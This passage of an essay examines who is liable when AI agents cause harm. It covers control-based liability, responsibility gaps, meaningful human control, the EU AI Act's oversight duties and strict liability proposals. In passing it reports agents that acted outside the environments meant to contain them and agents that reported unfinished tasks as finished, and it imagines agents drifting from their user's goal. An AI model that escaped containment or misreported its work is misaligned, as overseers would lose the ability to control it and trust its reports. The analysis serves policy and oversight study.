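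At levels 1 and 2, agents do narrow tasks under close supervision, and the user is mostly liable. At level 5, agents choose and carry out tasks with little human involvement, and developers bear more of the liability. Interface is less clear about the levels in between. In its summary, responsibility starts to move towards developers at level 3, but in its main text it still expects users to be liable at that level. The brief suggests that strict liability may suit level 5, and also level 4 if approval steps and similar checks do not reduce the risk enough.

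Users would keep some liability even at level 5. No authority approves agents before they go on sale, so Interface wants users to remain responsible for choosing an agent carefully.

The scale has only two groups, developers and users. Everyone who shapes the agent's functions counts as a developer, and Interface suggests holding them jointly responsible so that an injured person does not have to work out which one was at fault. But the employer in the flight example fits both groups, because it uses the agent and also shapes what the agent can do by choosing its tools and setting the $500 rule. The scale also gives a whole agent one level, though an agent may need approval for every payment but none for emails.

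Yao avoids this last problem by classifying the particular step that caused the harm. The framework draws on the philosopher Michael Bratman's work on how people plan and act together. Yao does not claim that software truly shares plans with people, only that the comparison helps to show where a task went off course. Each kind of interaction is matched to existing American legal rules:

| Interaction | Legal rules | Who is likely to be liable |
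|---|---|---|
| Tool use: a person directs each step | Product defects and failure to warn | The maker, if the tool was defective |
| Joint planning: the agent works out how to reach a person's goal | The control test for independent contractors | The developer or operator that left a risky action unrestricted, unless the user controlled or knowingly approved it |
| Joint planning: a person acts on the agent's advice | Professional malpractice and negligent misrepresentation | The professional, if the product made its uncertainty clear; the developer, if it did not |
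| Drift: the agent replaces the person's goal | Frolic and detour, then strict product liability | The developer |

To classify a step, a court would look in the agent's logs for the answers to four questions:

1. Did a person set an overall goal?
2. Does a chain of subgoals or tool calls connect that goal to the harmful step?
3. Was the step within the agent's permissions?
4. Did the agent take a high-risk step, such as one that is irreversible or affects other people, without asking for confirmation?

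Buying the $310 ticket counts as joint planning because the employee set a goal, the purchase was a means to it, and the agent had permission to buy. But the ticket was nonrefundable, so the agent arguably should have asked for confirmation, and Yao would hold whoever failed to build in that check responsible. If the agent had instead sold the company's frequent-flyer points to buy an upgrade nobody wanted, it would have been pursuing a new goal. This would count as drift, and the developer would be strictly liable.

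Yao's use of the contractor test is open to question. Yao compares the employee to someone who hires an independent contractor, because she chose the goal and left the method to the agent. But her company kept the right to control the method, so legally it looks more like the agent's employer. Software also cannot be sued as a human contractor can. Yao fills this gap by comparing the developer to someone who gave a contractor dangerous tools without limiting their use. That may be good policy, but it goes beyond the ordinary contractor rule.

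The framework also depends on logs, which are often kept by the company that may be sued. Yao suggests courts should hold missing or selective logs against the company responsible for them. If a user knowingly switches an agent to autonomous mode, the log would record this, and her choice could increase her share of the fault. Yao has not yet tested the framework against court decisions, and acknowledges that people may get used to clicking through confirmation requests.

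Mukherjee and Chang doubt that courts can trace harm back to particular human decisions in this way. They argue that tort law, the law of compensation for wrongs, works for AI as long as either the user has a lot of control or the developer can clearly foresee the harm. If someone has ChatGPT draft a contract and signs it without correcting its errors, the user had control and is likely to be liable. If a company sells an AI tool for diagnosing one medical condition, the user has less control, but the company can foresee how the tool might fail.

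AI agents can weaken both people's control over what a system does and their ability to foresee it. Agents' behaviour varies by chance, changes as people interact with them and adapts to new tasks. Someone who can't program may appear to be in control when accepting an agent's code, but be unable to notice a security flaw in it. An agent built to draft contracts may end up making financial forecasts that its developer never planned for. Mukherjee and Chang conclude that courts should stop trying to separate the human's contribution from the machine's. They favour strict or no-fault liability for the business best placed to manage the risk in advance.

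This is a serious objection to any rule that requires a court to find who controlled a particular act. It is a weaker objection to a rule based on control over the general risk, since being "best placed to manage the risk" is itself a form of control. Mukherjee and Chang's argument is stronger for copyright, which they discuss alongside tort, than for accidents. A court may need to know whether an idea came from the person or the machine to decide who wrote a report, but it can often decide who should pay for a wrong ticket by looking at what the agent did and which safeguards each company could have used.

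Foresight may not disappear as completely as they suggest. Yao cites the legal scholar Anat Lior's argument that developers can foresee a type of failure without foreseeing each instance. A developer may know that its agent sometimes misreads dates, even if it could not have predicted the mistake with this ticket. Yao accepts that such foresight could establish a duty to take care, but doubts that it would help a court divide the blame among several companies.

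### Regulators and courts

American officials have begun to apply similar reasoning to companies that use agents. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, spoke about agents at a Reuters event on 25 September 2026. According to Zweifel-Keegan in *A view from DC*, Ferguson said that "if someone tells a tool to do something, and the tool does it", nobody would ask what to do about the tool. In his view, talking about agents as if they were people helps companies avoid liability for results they caused. He also said that audit trails "tell the real story".

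Ferguson's comparison works best when an agent follows its instructions, but nobody told the employer's agent to buy a ticket for the wrong day. The comparison also doesn't settle how to divide liability between the company that gave the instruction and the one that built the tool. Ferguson has been reluctant to penalise toolmakers for what their customers do. In 2024 he dissented when the FTC acted against Rytr, whose AI writing tool could produce fake reviews, and the agency later cancelled its order.

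The FTC is investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and the AI evaluator METR, in part over agents that acted outside the closed environments meant to contain them. The companies' failure to prevent those actions may matter more in the investigation than the instructions they gave the agents.

Some state laws also stop companies from blaming the software. Yao explains that under California's AB 316, a defendant that developed, modified or used an AI system cannot rely on the system's autonomy as a complete defence. Mills (2026), in *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims*, describes a Connecticut law that since October 2026 has barred employers from using AI as a defence to discrimination claims. Neither law specifies how much each company should pay.

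Control is not enough for liability when a law also requires intent. According to Zweifel-Keegan, the Georgetown law professor Paul Ohm told a Senate hearing that American hacking laws are poorly suited to agents for this reason. The main federal statute covers people who intentionally access a computer, and an operator may not have intended its agent to break into anything.

The best-known court case about AI and agency law is *Mobley v. Workday*. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40, sued Workday in 2023, alleging that its screening tools discriminated against applicants. He said he had applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's recruitment software and been rejected every time. The company replied that it supplied the software and was not the employer.

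In July 2024, Judge Rita Lin allowed the main part of Mobley's case against Workday to continue. Federal discrimination laws cover an employer's agents as well as the employer. Mobley had alleged that employers handed Workday one of their traditional jobs, deciding which applicants to reject or move forward. Lin held that this allegation was enough, at that early stage, for Workday to count as the employers' agent. On Mobley's account, the software took part in hiring decisions and did more than apply the employers' criteria by rote.

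The "agent" in this ruling is Workday, a company that can sign contracts and pay damages, so Lin did not need to decide whether software can be a legal agent. Her reasoning resembles the autonomy scale in that a supplier is more exposed to liability when its product makes more of the decision. Mukherjee and Chang note, however, that American discrimination law holds employers liable for screening tools even when a supplier built them.

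In May 2025, Lin provisionally let applicants bring age discrimination claims against Workday as a group. In June 2026, she let claims under California law and a federal disability claim go ahead, according to Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026). Workday denies the allegations and says its tools do not make hiring decisions.

On 10 November 2026, Workday asked Lin to break up the age discrimination group, which more than 15,000 people had joined, and to stop applicants from bringing other claims as a class. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) quotes the company calling itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge". Workday also says each customer switches on and configures the disputed features. If so, the division of control may differ between employers, which would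 make it harder to judge all the claims together. According to Mills, the hearing on the age discrimination group is on 9 March 2027. No court has yet decided whether Workday's tools discriminated against anyone.

### Does agency law fit software?

*Agents Aren't Agents*, a paper by Inyoung Cheong and others, argues that agency law is a poor model for AI. Software cannot consent, own property or lose a licence. It also cannot give one person the undivided loyalty that the law expects of a human agent, because several parties influence its behaviour and a developer's safety rules may override what the user wants.

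The authors do not think that making software completely loyal to its user would solve this. Suppose a seller asks an estate agent to describe a cracked house as well maintained. A human agent might refuse for fear of losing her licence or being sued. Software has no such fear, so it would need safety rules that put the law above the seller's wishes. The threat of liability can improve the software's behaviour only if it leads the company behind the software to make changes.

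*Agents Aren't Agents* also argues that *respondeat superior* is a poor fit for software, because the usual signs that an employee acted outside the job, such as drunkenness or a personal purpose, have no clear equivalent in most AI agent failures.

Supporters of the control view can reply that they need only the part of agency law that makes a principal answer to outsiders for what an agent does, not the part that governs what the agent owes the principal, such as loyalty and care. An injured pedestrian can claim from a cart driver's employer without showing that the driver was loyal. The EU's expert group borrowed only the rules on liability to outsiders in 2019. It recommended that an operator who uses autonomous technology in place of a human helper should be as liable for the technology as for the helper, which does not require the technology to consent to anything.

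*Agents Aren't Agents* ends up close to this position. It describes an imaginary literary agency, LitAI, that uses AI agents to represent new writers. The paper argues that LitAI should be their legal agent and take full responsibility for what the software does. Every deviation by the software would count as within the scope of its job.

However, this rule is harsher than the one for human employees, because an employer can escape liability when an employee goes on a frolic. LitAI could not. Its control over the software would make it liable without limiting what it is liable for. Yao keeps the exception for frolics but makes the developer pay for them. If LitAI's software abandoned its task and began publishing attacks on rival authors, LitAI would be liable under this rule, while the software's developer would be liable under Yao's.

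## The view that control must be meaningful before anyone is blamed

A court could make a company like LitAI pay for its software's mistakes even if nobody there did anything wrong. But most people think it unfair to blame someone for an event she could not influence. Philosophers call this principle the control condition on moral responsibility. Supporters of meaningful human control accept the condition and add that a person in the room with a stop button does not always have enough control to deserve blame.

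The philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza published an influential version of the control condition in 1998. In their view, people are morally responsible for an action only if they had "guidance control" over it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven break this idea into two parts in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018).

The first part is that the process leading to the action must respond to reasons. Given a strong reason to act differently, the process would lead to a different action in a wide enough range of circumstances. Someone with severe agoraphobia may see a stranger in danger outside and know that she ought to help, but be unable to leave the house because her decision-making does not respond to the reason she recognises.

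Second, the process must be the person's own, which rules out brainwashing. She must believe, on good evidence, that her choices affect the world and that others may praise or blame her for them. Someone who knowingly settles an important matter by tossing a coin meets this requirement and cannot avoid blame by pointing to the coin.

### The responsibility gap

Matthias, in *The responsibility gap* (2004), argued that machines that learn break the control condition. The argument has five steps:

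1. People are responsible for an outcome only if they know the relevant facts and can choose freely among alternatives.
2. The maker of an ordinary machine hands control to the operator through the operating manual, which describes how the machine will behave. If a candle burns down a house in normal use, the owner is responsible. If the candle explodes, the maker is, because no owner expects that.
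3. A learning machine changes its own rules as it works, so no manual can describe its behaviour in advance. Its makers cannot simply read what a neural network has learned, and a machine that learns by trial and error has to make some errors.
4. Operators often cannot make up for this by watching, because the machine works too fast or has information they lack.
5. For a growing number of machine actions, therefore, nobody has enough control to be fairly held responsible.

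One of Matthias's examples is a lift system that learns an office tower's traffic patterns. It leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and the missed meeting costs a lot of money. The manufacturer could not have predicted this, because the system had adjusted itself since leaving the factory. Matthias did not expect people to give up such machines, since simpler ones cannot do the same jobs.

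Only some of this applies to AI agents. The model behind the employer's travel agent may not change between bookings. If so, the third step does not apply as Matthias wrote it. But the agent's behaviour still depends on what it reads while making a booking, and a coordinator cannot follow every tool call.

The argument is weakest on control over general risk. In a footnote, Matthias allows that the manufacturer might be responsible for selling the lifts without a proper warning, but sets this aside as a different point. In another footnote, Matthias also dismisses statistics about how well most lifts perform, because they do not guarantee that any one lift will work. Yet people often blame someone for ignoring such statistics, as when a developer knows how often its agent misreads dates and tells no one.

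Matthias also discusses moral responsibility and legal liability together. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven point out that some kinds of liability require only a fairly simple causal link to the harm. The argument therefore shows, at most, a gap in blame rather than in compensation.

### Can anyone close the gap?

One reply is to trace responsibility to an earlier choice. A drunk driver may be unable to control the car when it crashes, but is responsible for having chosen to drink and drive. Similarly, a manager who lets an untested agent spend company money is responsible for that choice, whatever the agent buys. This reply works when the earlier choice was careless, but not when everyone took reasonable care and the agent caused harm anyway.

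Another reply is that people can accept responsibility in advance. Matthias thought operators of ordinary machines already do so by switching the machines on. An employer could do it openly by naming a manager to answer for every booking.

Roorda made a similar proposal in the debate about autonomous weapons, arguing that a commander keeps sufficient control over a weapon by following NATO's targeting procedures before launching it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven object that giving commanders a duty to understand a weapon does not ensure that they understand it. The commander would have to judge how accurate the weapon is, whether it can comply with the laws of war in that particular place, whether the enemy could tamper with it and whether staff could deactivate it immediately. Agreeing to take the blame without being able to judge these things does not make the blame fair. A company could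 exploit such an agreement to turn a junior employee into a moral crumple zone.

*Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) builds on earlier work by Maximilian Kiener and denies that there is any gap. It distinguishes being answerable for a harm from being to blame for it. An answerable person owes the people affected an explanation. She may justify what happened, or admit that it was wrong but offer an excuse, and she is open to blame only if she can do neither.

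The philosopher David Shoemaker argues that people are not answerable for harms they had no opportunity to foresee. Kiener replies that they may have had an earlier opportunity to take precautions against that type of harm, and that this is enough to make them answerable. On this account, the person who sets up an agent remains answerable even if she did everything right, and the company that built it may be answerable too. Each can be fully answerable, because one party's responsibility does not reduce the other's.

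Under this reply, somebody always has to give an explanation. It still leaves nobody to blame when nobody was at fault, which was the problem Matthias raised, though it is debatable whether blame is needed in such a case. Baum and colleagues treat compensation as a separate question.

### Tracking and tracing

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven would rather prevent the gap by designing systems differently. The phrase "meaningful human control" was already common in the weapons debate. According to *Human-controllable AI* (Liu and Xu, 2025), the campaign group Article 36 introduced it in a 2013 report on British weapons. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven gave it a more exact meaning by adapting the two parts of guidance control. They treat the person and the machine as one decision-making system, which must meet two conditions.

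**Tracking** means that the system responds to the relevant moral reasons of the relevant people and to the facts that bear on those reasons, so its behaviour would change if the reasons or facts did. Good results alone do not show this. One image classifier learned to tell wolves from huskies by detecting snow, because most of the wolf photographs had snow in the background. Its answers were right until it was given a photograph of a husky in the snow, which it labelled a wolf.

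**Tracing** means that at least one person involved in designing or using the system can answer for what it does. That person must understand, or be in a position to understand, what the system can do, what effects it may have, and that others may legitimately hold her responsible for those effects.

The employer's travel agent could pass the tracking test but fail the tracing test. Suppose it buys a flexible fare when a conference date looks uncertain and avoids late arrivals before a morning talk, so that its purchases change when the travellers' reasons change. The product maker's engineers know that it occasionally confuses the dates of rescheduled conferences, but they assume that customers check for this, and they do not feel responsible for the bookings. The employer's travel manager knows that her colleagues will hold her responsible, but after a short sales demonstration she believes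 that the agent never gets a date wrong. No single person both understands the agent's limits and recognises their own responsibility for its bookings. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe the same split between programmers who know a weapon's limits and commanders who overestimate it, and conclude that this split leaves a responsibility gap.

Suppose instead that the manager has tested the agent on 500 old bookings. She knows that it always buys the cheapest ticket, whether the traveller speaks at nine in the morning or four in the afternoon, and she accepts that colleagues will blame her if someone misses a talk. She satisfies the tracing condition, but the agent fails the tracking condition because the time of the talk doesn't affect what it buys. She may still deserve blame for using it, as the drunk driver does for driving.

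The second verdict depends on whose reasons are relevant. If they are the manager's, and she cares only about price, the agent tracks them perfectly. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept this consequence. In their example, a commander knowingly uses a weapon that cannot comply with the laws of war, because it gives her an advantage. The weapon is under meaningful human control, and she is clearly culpable. They leave the question of which reasons a system should track to moral and political argument, and those reasons may belong to designers or legislators as well as operators. Two people can therefore agree on all the facts about an agent but disagree about whether it is under meaningful control.

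### Agents that choose their own steps

Tracking is harder to check when an agent takes thousands of small steps. Baum and colleagues imagine an agent that handles dozens of emails and meeting requests an hour for a professor who heads a research group. Over a week it declines many meetings, each for a sensible reason, such as a clash with an earlier appointment. But most of the people it turns away are students, because they tend to ask at short notice, and the professor considers supervising students one of her main duties. She would object to the pattern, but no single refusal would have alerted her to it.

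Baum and colleagues explain the failure using a distinction that Giulio Mecacci and Santoni de Sio drew in 2020. Proximal reasons concern the action at hand, such as the reason to brake now. Distal reasons are broader plans and values, such as wanting to get home safely rather than quickly. A self-driving car can respond well to proximal reasons but not to distal ones. The professor's agent likewise handled each request sensibly but neglected her commitment to her students.

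If the professor approved every action, she would lose the benefit of having an agent. If she only reviewed the results, she would discover some harms too late. Baum and colleagues therefore argue that oversight also has to be anticipatory. Before the agent starts, she writes what they call a normative agenda, which covers four things:

- **purposes**, such as keeping her calendar workable, and which of them takes priority in a conflict;
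- **limits on what the agent may do**, such as never forwarding unpublished manuscripts;
- **considerations to weigh when the rules do not settle a case**, such as the importance of seeing students;
- **triggers for handing a decision back to her**, such as an unusual request or a run of refusals to the same group.

After the agent has worked for a while, the operator looks through its records for patterns, revises the agenda and repeats the process. She still intervenes during the work, but mainly in response to a trigger.

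For this to work, the agenda must be able to express reasons and exceptions as well as fixed rules. The records must be readable enough for the operator to spot patterns across many actions, and her revisions must reach the agent promptly and reliably. Baum and colleagues doubt that current agents meet these requirements. They cite a live test in which researchers found eleven kinds of failure, including agents reporting unfinished tasks as finished. They conclude that operators should postpone high-risk uses until agents meet the requirements.

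The agenda also gives people a basis for judging the professor. If she wrote it carelessly or never read the records, she may be to blame. If she did her part and the agent ignored a reasonable agenda, the agent's provider is accountable. This is a fairer test than asking whether she could have stopped a particular email, although Baum and colleagues acknowledge that agendas and inspections can become paperwork that gives only an illusion of control.

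The account covers only a single person supervising one or more agents. It does not yet cover organisations, several people sharing oversight, or agents that negotiate with one another, so it excludes the employer in the flight example, where several people share the oversight.

An agenda also assumes that people know roughly what they want beforehand. Cao (2026), in *What Makes Creation Human?*, argues that the original tracking condition does not account for how reasons form and change while a person works with AI. Cao is writing about authorship, but an employee using an agent to book travel may also realise, on seeing the fares, that she would rather take the train. In Cao's terms, she has control only if her new reason can still redirect the task, so she would lack control if the agent had already bought the ticket.

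### Human oversight in the EU's AI Act

The EU has turned part of this idea into legal duties. Article 14 of the AI Act requires providers, the companies that develop AI systems and put them on the market, to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. High-risk uses include recruitment, so the article would usually cover an agent that screens job applicants but not an ordinary flight-booking agent.

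The people assigned to oversee a system must be able to do five things:

1. understand what it can and cannot do, and monitor it well enough to notice faults and unexpected behaviour;
2. stay alert to automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too much;
3. interpret its output correctly;
4. decide not to use it in a particular case, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
5. intervene, or stop it with a button or similar procedure that brings it to a safe halt.

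These abilities resemble seeing, understanding, stopping and undoing, which are four of the six parts of control over an agent. Article 14, as reproduced on the law firm Mishcon de Reya's website, qualifies them with "as appropriate and proportionate". Oversight must also match the system's risks, level of autonomy and context of use. Providers can build the necessary measures into the system or specify measures for the deployer to put in place.

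Article 26 requires deployers, the Act's word for operators, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give those people support. Deployers must also take steps to ensure that staff use the system according to its instructions. A recruitment firm could not meet the oversight duty by assigning an untrained intern who has no power to reverse a rejection.

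None of this applies yet. The duties for high-risk systems were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force six days earlier and postponed them, as the law firm White & Case explains in *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14*, the oversight rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices.

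The five abilities suit a system that gives one recommendation at a time. If an agent rejects 400 applicants overnight, the recruiter may have nothing left to interrupt by morning. Baum and colleagues argue that oversight under Article 14 can include setting an agenda in advance, because the article requires effective oversight and watching individual actions is not effective for agents. On their reading, deployers would write the agenda under Article 26, and providers would have to build agents that can follow it. It is unclear whether a detailed agenda could count as a "substantial modification" of the system. If it did, the deployer would take on a provider's duties as well.

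Spain's AI agency, AESIA, hosts an official guideline on Article 14 for high-risk systems. Singapore's 2026 framework, which includes the Dayos case study, deals with agents directly.

A company that breaks the oversight rules may face a fine, but Articles 14 and 26 do not settle who is to blame for a particular harm or who must compensate the victim. They still help in judging blame, because a supervisor who lacked the five abilities has a good excuse, and her employer has to explain why she lacked them.

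### How much control is enough?

Tracking is a matter of degree, and Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven say designers may need to set a reasonable threshold for each purpose. A robot in a hospital should respond more readily to signs of distress than one in a shop. A self-driving car must always obey the traffic rules and should follow some unwritten customs of the road. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven do not say how often an agent can ignore a relevant reason and still be under meaningful control, so researchers who later tried to quantify this have had to choose their own measures.

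Designers can also make the threshold easier to reach by changing the system's surroundings. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven suggest giving automated cars their own lanes if they cannot drive safely around cyclists. An employer could similarly let its AI travel agent buy only refundable tickets. The agent would still misread dates as often, but its mistakes would do less harm.

Liu and Xu conclude that meaningful human control has no universally accepted definition and is more a philosophy than a theory people can apply directly. They propose matching control to risk. AI would act alone on routine tasks, people would supervise moderately risky ones, and people would make the final decision when the stakes are high. This scheme is easier to apply, but someone still has to decide which tasks belong in which group.

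More control is not always better. The philosopher Sven Nyholm describes a dilemma about humanoid robots that are, or seem to be, persons. Losing control of them might be dangerous, but keeping complete control might be wrong because it would be, or at least represent, controlling a person. Nyholm suggests not making robots humanoid without a strong reason.

One answer to the dilemma is to aim for "considerable" control. Complete control over an advanced AI system is practically impossible, and it would defeat the purpose of giving the system any autonomy. Controlling another person can also be acceptable within the limits of a role. For example, an employer may check an employee's work but not dictate her religion. This answer makes the dilemma less severe, but "considerable" means only extensive and robust enough for the context, so the threshold is as vague as before. The moral half of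 the dilemma hardly arises for software that nobody mistakes for a person.

People may also mean different things by "human control". Shi and DiFranzo (2026), in *Human Control Is the Anchor, Not the Answer*, compared two new Reddit communities. r/openclaw discusses OpenClaw, software for running an agent on one's own computer. r/moltbook discusses Moltbook, a social network where AI agents post and humans mostly watch.

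The researchers collected 2,733 posts and comments up to 6 February 2026. Both communities became active only on 30 January, so the data cover about a week. The researchers grouped the material into 698 threads and sorted the threads into three topics using a topic model, a statistical method that finds words that tend to occur together. One analyst then matched each topic to a theme such as "human control" or "reliability".

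Human control accounted for 55% of the discussion in r/openclaw and 20% in r/moltbook, where reliability made up 79%. The communities differed by 0.42 on a scale from 0 (identical distributions) to 1 (no overlap). Shi and DiFranzo conclude that OpenClaw users understood control as limits on what an agent may do, such as permissions and ways to undo its actions. Moltbook users were more concerned with whether an agent's posts were legitimate and who should answer for them.

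The statistics show that the two groups talked about different things, but not that they defined control differently. Neither "control" nor "oversight" is among the top words listed for any topic, so the themes depend heavily on the analyst's judgement. The names "openclaw" and "moltbook" are among those words, so the model may have separated the threads partly by product. The proposed difference is still plausible, and it would affect which safeguards people want. A spending limit would reassure someone whose agent can use her bank account, but it would not help a Moltbook reader work out who is responsible for a post.

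## The view that liability should not depend on control

Someone can accept that nobody deserves blame for an event beyond their control and still think a company should pay for it. Supporters of this view are mainly concerned about people who never chose to deal with an agent.

Suppose a company's AI travel agent gets stuck in a loop over a holiday weekend and keeps reserving and cancelling every room in a small hotel. The hotel turns away real guests and loses $40,000. If liability depends on control, the hotel's owner has to find out who set the agent's permissions, who wrote its standing instructions, which firm's model it ran on and whether anyone was watching. The companies she would have to sue hold most of the records. If lawyers and experts would cost her $60,000, she won't sue, and she bears the whole loss.

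She could also do all this work and find that nobody had much control. Perhaps the company had left the agent on its default settings, the product maker had relied on the model, and the model's developer had known nothing about the hotel. Matthias described such a responsibility gap for blame. Tying compensation to control would extend the gap to compensation.

The companies can plan for such accidents even if they cannot prevent each one. Say the product maker has 10,000 customers, and each customer's agent has a one-in-1,000 chance of causing a $40,000 loss in a given year. The maker can expect about ten losses a year, costing $400,000 in total, and can cover them by charging each customer $40 more. The hotel owner cannot do the same, because she does not know which bookings come from agents.

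### Enterprise risk

Judges often justify making employers pay under vicarious liability by appealing to enterprise risk rather than control. On this rationale, a business that creates a risk in pursuit of its own aims should bear the cost when the risk causes harm. Vicarious liability still depends partly on control, since American courts use the right to control to decide who counts as an employee.

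In *Ira S. Bushey & Sons v. United States* (1968), a Coast Guard ship was under repair in a floating dry dock in Brooklyn. A sailor came back drunk from shore leave and turned some wheels on the dock wall, which opened valves and flooded the dock's tanks. The ship slid off its blocks. Nobody had told the sailor to touch the wheels, and flooding the dock did not benefit the Coast Guard. The appeals court still held the government liable. Judge Henry Friendly reasoned that damage by sailors coming and going is a characteristic risk of keeping a crew on a ship. He added that the government would not have been liable if the sailor had set fire to the bar where he had been drinking.

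The Supreme Court of Canada used similar reasoning in *Bazley v. Curry* (1999). A foundation ran homes for troubled children, and one of its employees sexually abused a boy in his care. The foundation had checked the man before hiring him and did not know what he was doing. The court held it liable anyway because the job had given him intimate authority over children, which greatly increased the risk of abuse. The foundation was a charity, so liability based on enterprise risk does not strictly require that the party who pays made a profit.

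This reasoning suits AI agents better than the rule about frolics does. A court would ask whether getting stuck in a loop is a typical way for such agents to fail, and would not have to ask whether the travel agent was still serving its employer's purposes when it emptied the hotel.

However, enterprise risk does not replace the control test. A contractor's work can be as much a part of a business as an employee's, yet the hirer is usually not liable for it. The theory is better at explaining why someone should pay without being at fault than at identifying who should pay. With AI agents, the two obvious candidates are the deployer and the developer.

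### Making the deployer pay

Huberman (2021), in *A Theory of Vicarious Liability for Autonomous-Machine-Caused Harm*, argues that the deployer should be liable. The paper covers physical machines such as self-driving cars and surgical robots, but the argument depends on their ability to learn and choose their own methods, so much of it also applies to software.

Huberman begins with the difficulties a victim would face under existing law. The designers and users may not have been able to foresee what the machine would do, and the immediate cause of the harm may be something it encountered after it left the factory. If these difficulties prevent her from proving negligence, the law treats her injury much like damage from a storm, and she receives no compensation.

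Huberman proposes holding human or corporate deployers liable for wrongful harm that their machines cause in the course of deployment. The machine would count as a "pure legal agent", meaning that its conduct could make the deployer liable even though the machine would not be a legal person.

The Institute for Law & AI's *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?* objects to such proposals because vicarious liability requires a tort by the employee, and software that owes no duties can hardly commit one. Huberman would have courts adopt an "intentional stance", describing the machine as if it had beliefs and goals. The Institute warns that treating software as a fictional human may lead judges to overlook real differences between software and humans. It prefers to give AI agents legal duties of their own.

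Huberman's rule is also narrower than ordinary strict liability, because liability depends on the quality of the agent's conduct, though not on whether the deployer was careless. A careful human clerk would not reserve and cancel every room in a hotel all weekend, so the company running the agent would owe the hotel $40,000. If the hotel had instead listed its rooms at $5 by mistake and the agent had booked one, the company would have a good argument that the agent had done nothing wrong, because a careful clerk might have done the same.

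A practical weakness of the proposal is that deployers vary a great deal. An airline can insure itself and negotiate with its suppliers, but a traveller running an agent on a personal account may have no insurance and no way to fix the software, and a court order against her may be worth little to the hotel.

### Making the developer pay

In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the law professor Gabriel Weil argues that developers of advanced AI should face strict liability because negligence law requires too little of them. A court in a negligence case usually asks whether the defendant skipped a reasonable precaution. If nobody yet knows how to make a powerful model reliably safe, a developer can take every known precaution and still release something very dangerous. Under strict liability, the developer would also have a reason to do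 more research first or delay the release.

Weil would classify the training and deployment of such models as an abnormally dangerous activity, like blasting. Huberman rejects that comparison because autonomous machines may be safer than the people they replace. Both could be right about different systems. Replacing tired drivers with better software lowers the risk on the road, while training a model that can break into computer networks may create a new risk. American courts also tend not to classify activities in common use as abnormally dangerous. That would count against applying the label to everyone who uses an agent, but less against applying it to training the most capable models, which few companies do.

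Ordinary damages cannot adequately deter a developer from risking a disaster that would cause more harm than it could pay for. Suppose releasing a model carries a one-in-1,000 chance of causing $10 trillion in harm, and the developer could pay at most $100 billion. The expected harm is $10 billion, but the developer's expected payment is only $100 million. It will ignore the other $9.9 billion when deciding whether to release the model.

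Weil proposes collecting the difference after smaller accidents that arise from the same kind of failure. If the release also carries a 10% chance of such an accident, extra damages of $99 billion if one happens would add $9.9 billion to the developer's expected costs. Lawyers call payments beyond the victim's loss punitive damages. American courts normally reserve them for malicious or reckless conduct and limit how far they can exceed the actual loss, so Weil's plan would require a considerable change in the law. Courts would also have to estimate the chance of a disaster that has never happened. Weil would also let governments require developers to carry insurance.

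The Future of Life Institute (2026), a campaign group, has published a model bill that would make developers of frontier AI (the most advanced models) strictly liable. Injured people could sue individually or as a class within six years of discovering the injury, and developers could not force them into private arbitration. They could also still bring existing claims for negligence and defective products.

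### Where negligence still works

Herbosch (2025) argues in *Liability for AI Agents* that people calling for a new legal regime exaggerate how unusual AI is. In an economic analysis, Herbosch treats agents as largely similar to traditional products and recommends specific fixes to existing law.

To prove causation, for example, the hotel owner would have to show that better testing would have prevented the loop, which may be difficult. Patients who sue a doctor face the same problem, because they might have stayed ill even with proper treatment. Courts have already developed ways to deal with that uncertainty, and Herbosch would extend them to AI.

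Herbosch argues for another reform, which would count inadequate training data as a manufacturing defect. American product law separates manufacturing defects, where an item departs from its intended design, from design defects, where the design itself is unsafe. The maker of a bottle that leaves the factory cracked is liable for that manufacturing defect however careful it was. For a design defect, the victim often has to show that a reasonable alternative design existed. The change in doctrine would be modest, but it would bring strict liability to a potentially large class of AI failures.

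Herbosch also distinguishes people by how much influence they have over the use of AI. A driver chooses to use a self-driving car, whereas a hospital patient may not know that AI is involved in her care. The case for liability without fault is stronger when the person harmed is the patient, who could not refuse the risk or pay less for accepting it. The hotel owner is like the patient, and the employer that bought the travel agent is more like the driver.

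Negligence is still a workable rule when the missing precaution is obvious. In the earlier example of the $310 ticket for the wrong day, a court could easily decide whether the employer should have asked travellers to confirm their dates. It would have much more trouble deciding how a developer should have trained a model not to get stuck in loops.

### What courts and legislatures have done

The best-known ruling about a company's responsibility for its chatbot is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024). After his grandmother died in 2022, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The chatbot told him he could buy a ticket and apply for the discount within 90 days. Air Canada's policy did not allow applications after travel, and the airline refused to refund the difference.

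A small-claims tribunal in British Columbia ordered Air Canada to pay about C$650 in damages, plus interest and fees. The tribunal understood the airline to be suggesting that its chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. It rejected this because the chatbot was just part of the airline's website.

The claim in *Moffatt* was for negligent misrepresentation, although people sometimes cite the case as an example of strict liability. The tribunal found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and it did so with almost no evidence about how the chatbot worked or who had built it. In practice, then, the claimant did not have to solve the hotel owner's problem. But the decision does not bind other courts, and it concerned a customer who relied on what a company told him rather than a stranger whom an agent harmed.

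California has dealt with Air Canada's argument by statute. AB 316, which took effect in January 2026, stops defendants from blaming an AI system's autonomy. It does not create a new right to sue or make anybody strictly liable, so the victim still has to prove a claim such as negligence. Defendants can still present evidence about what caused the harm, whether it was foreseeable and whether others were at fault.

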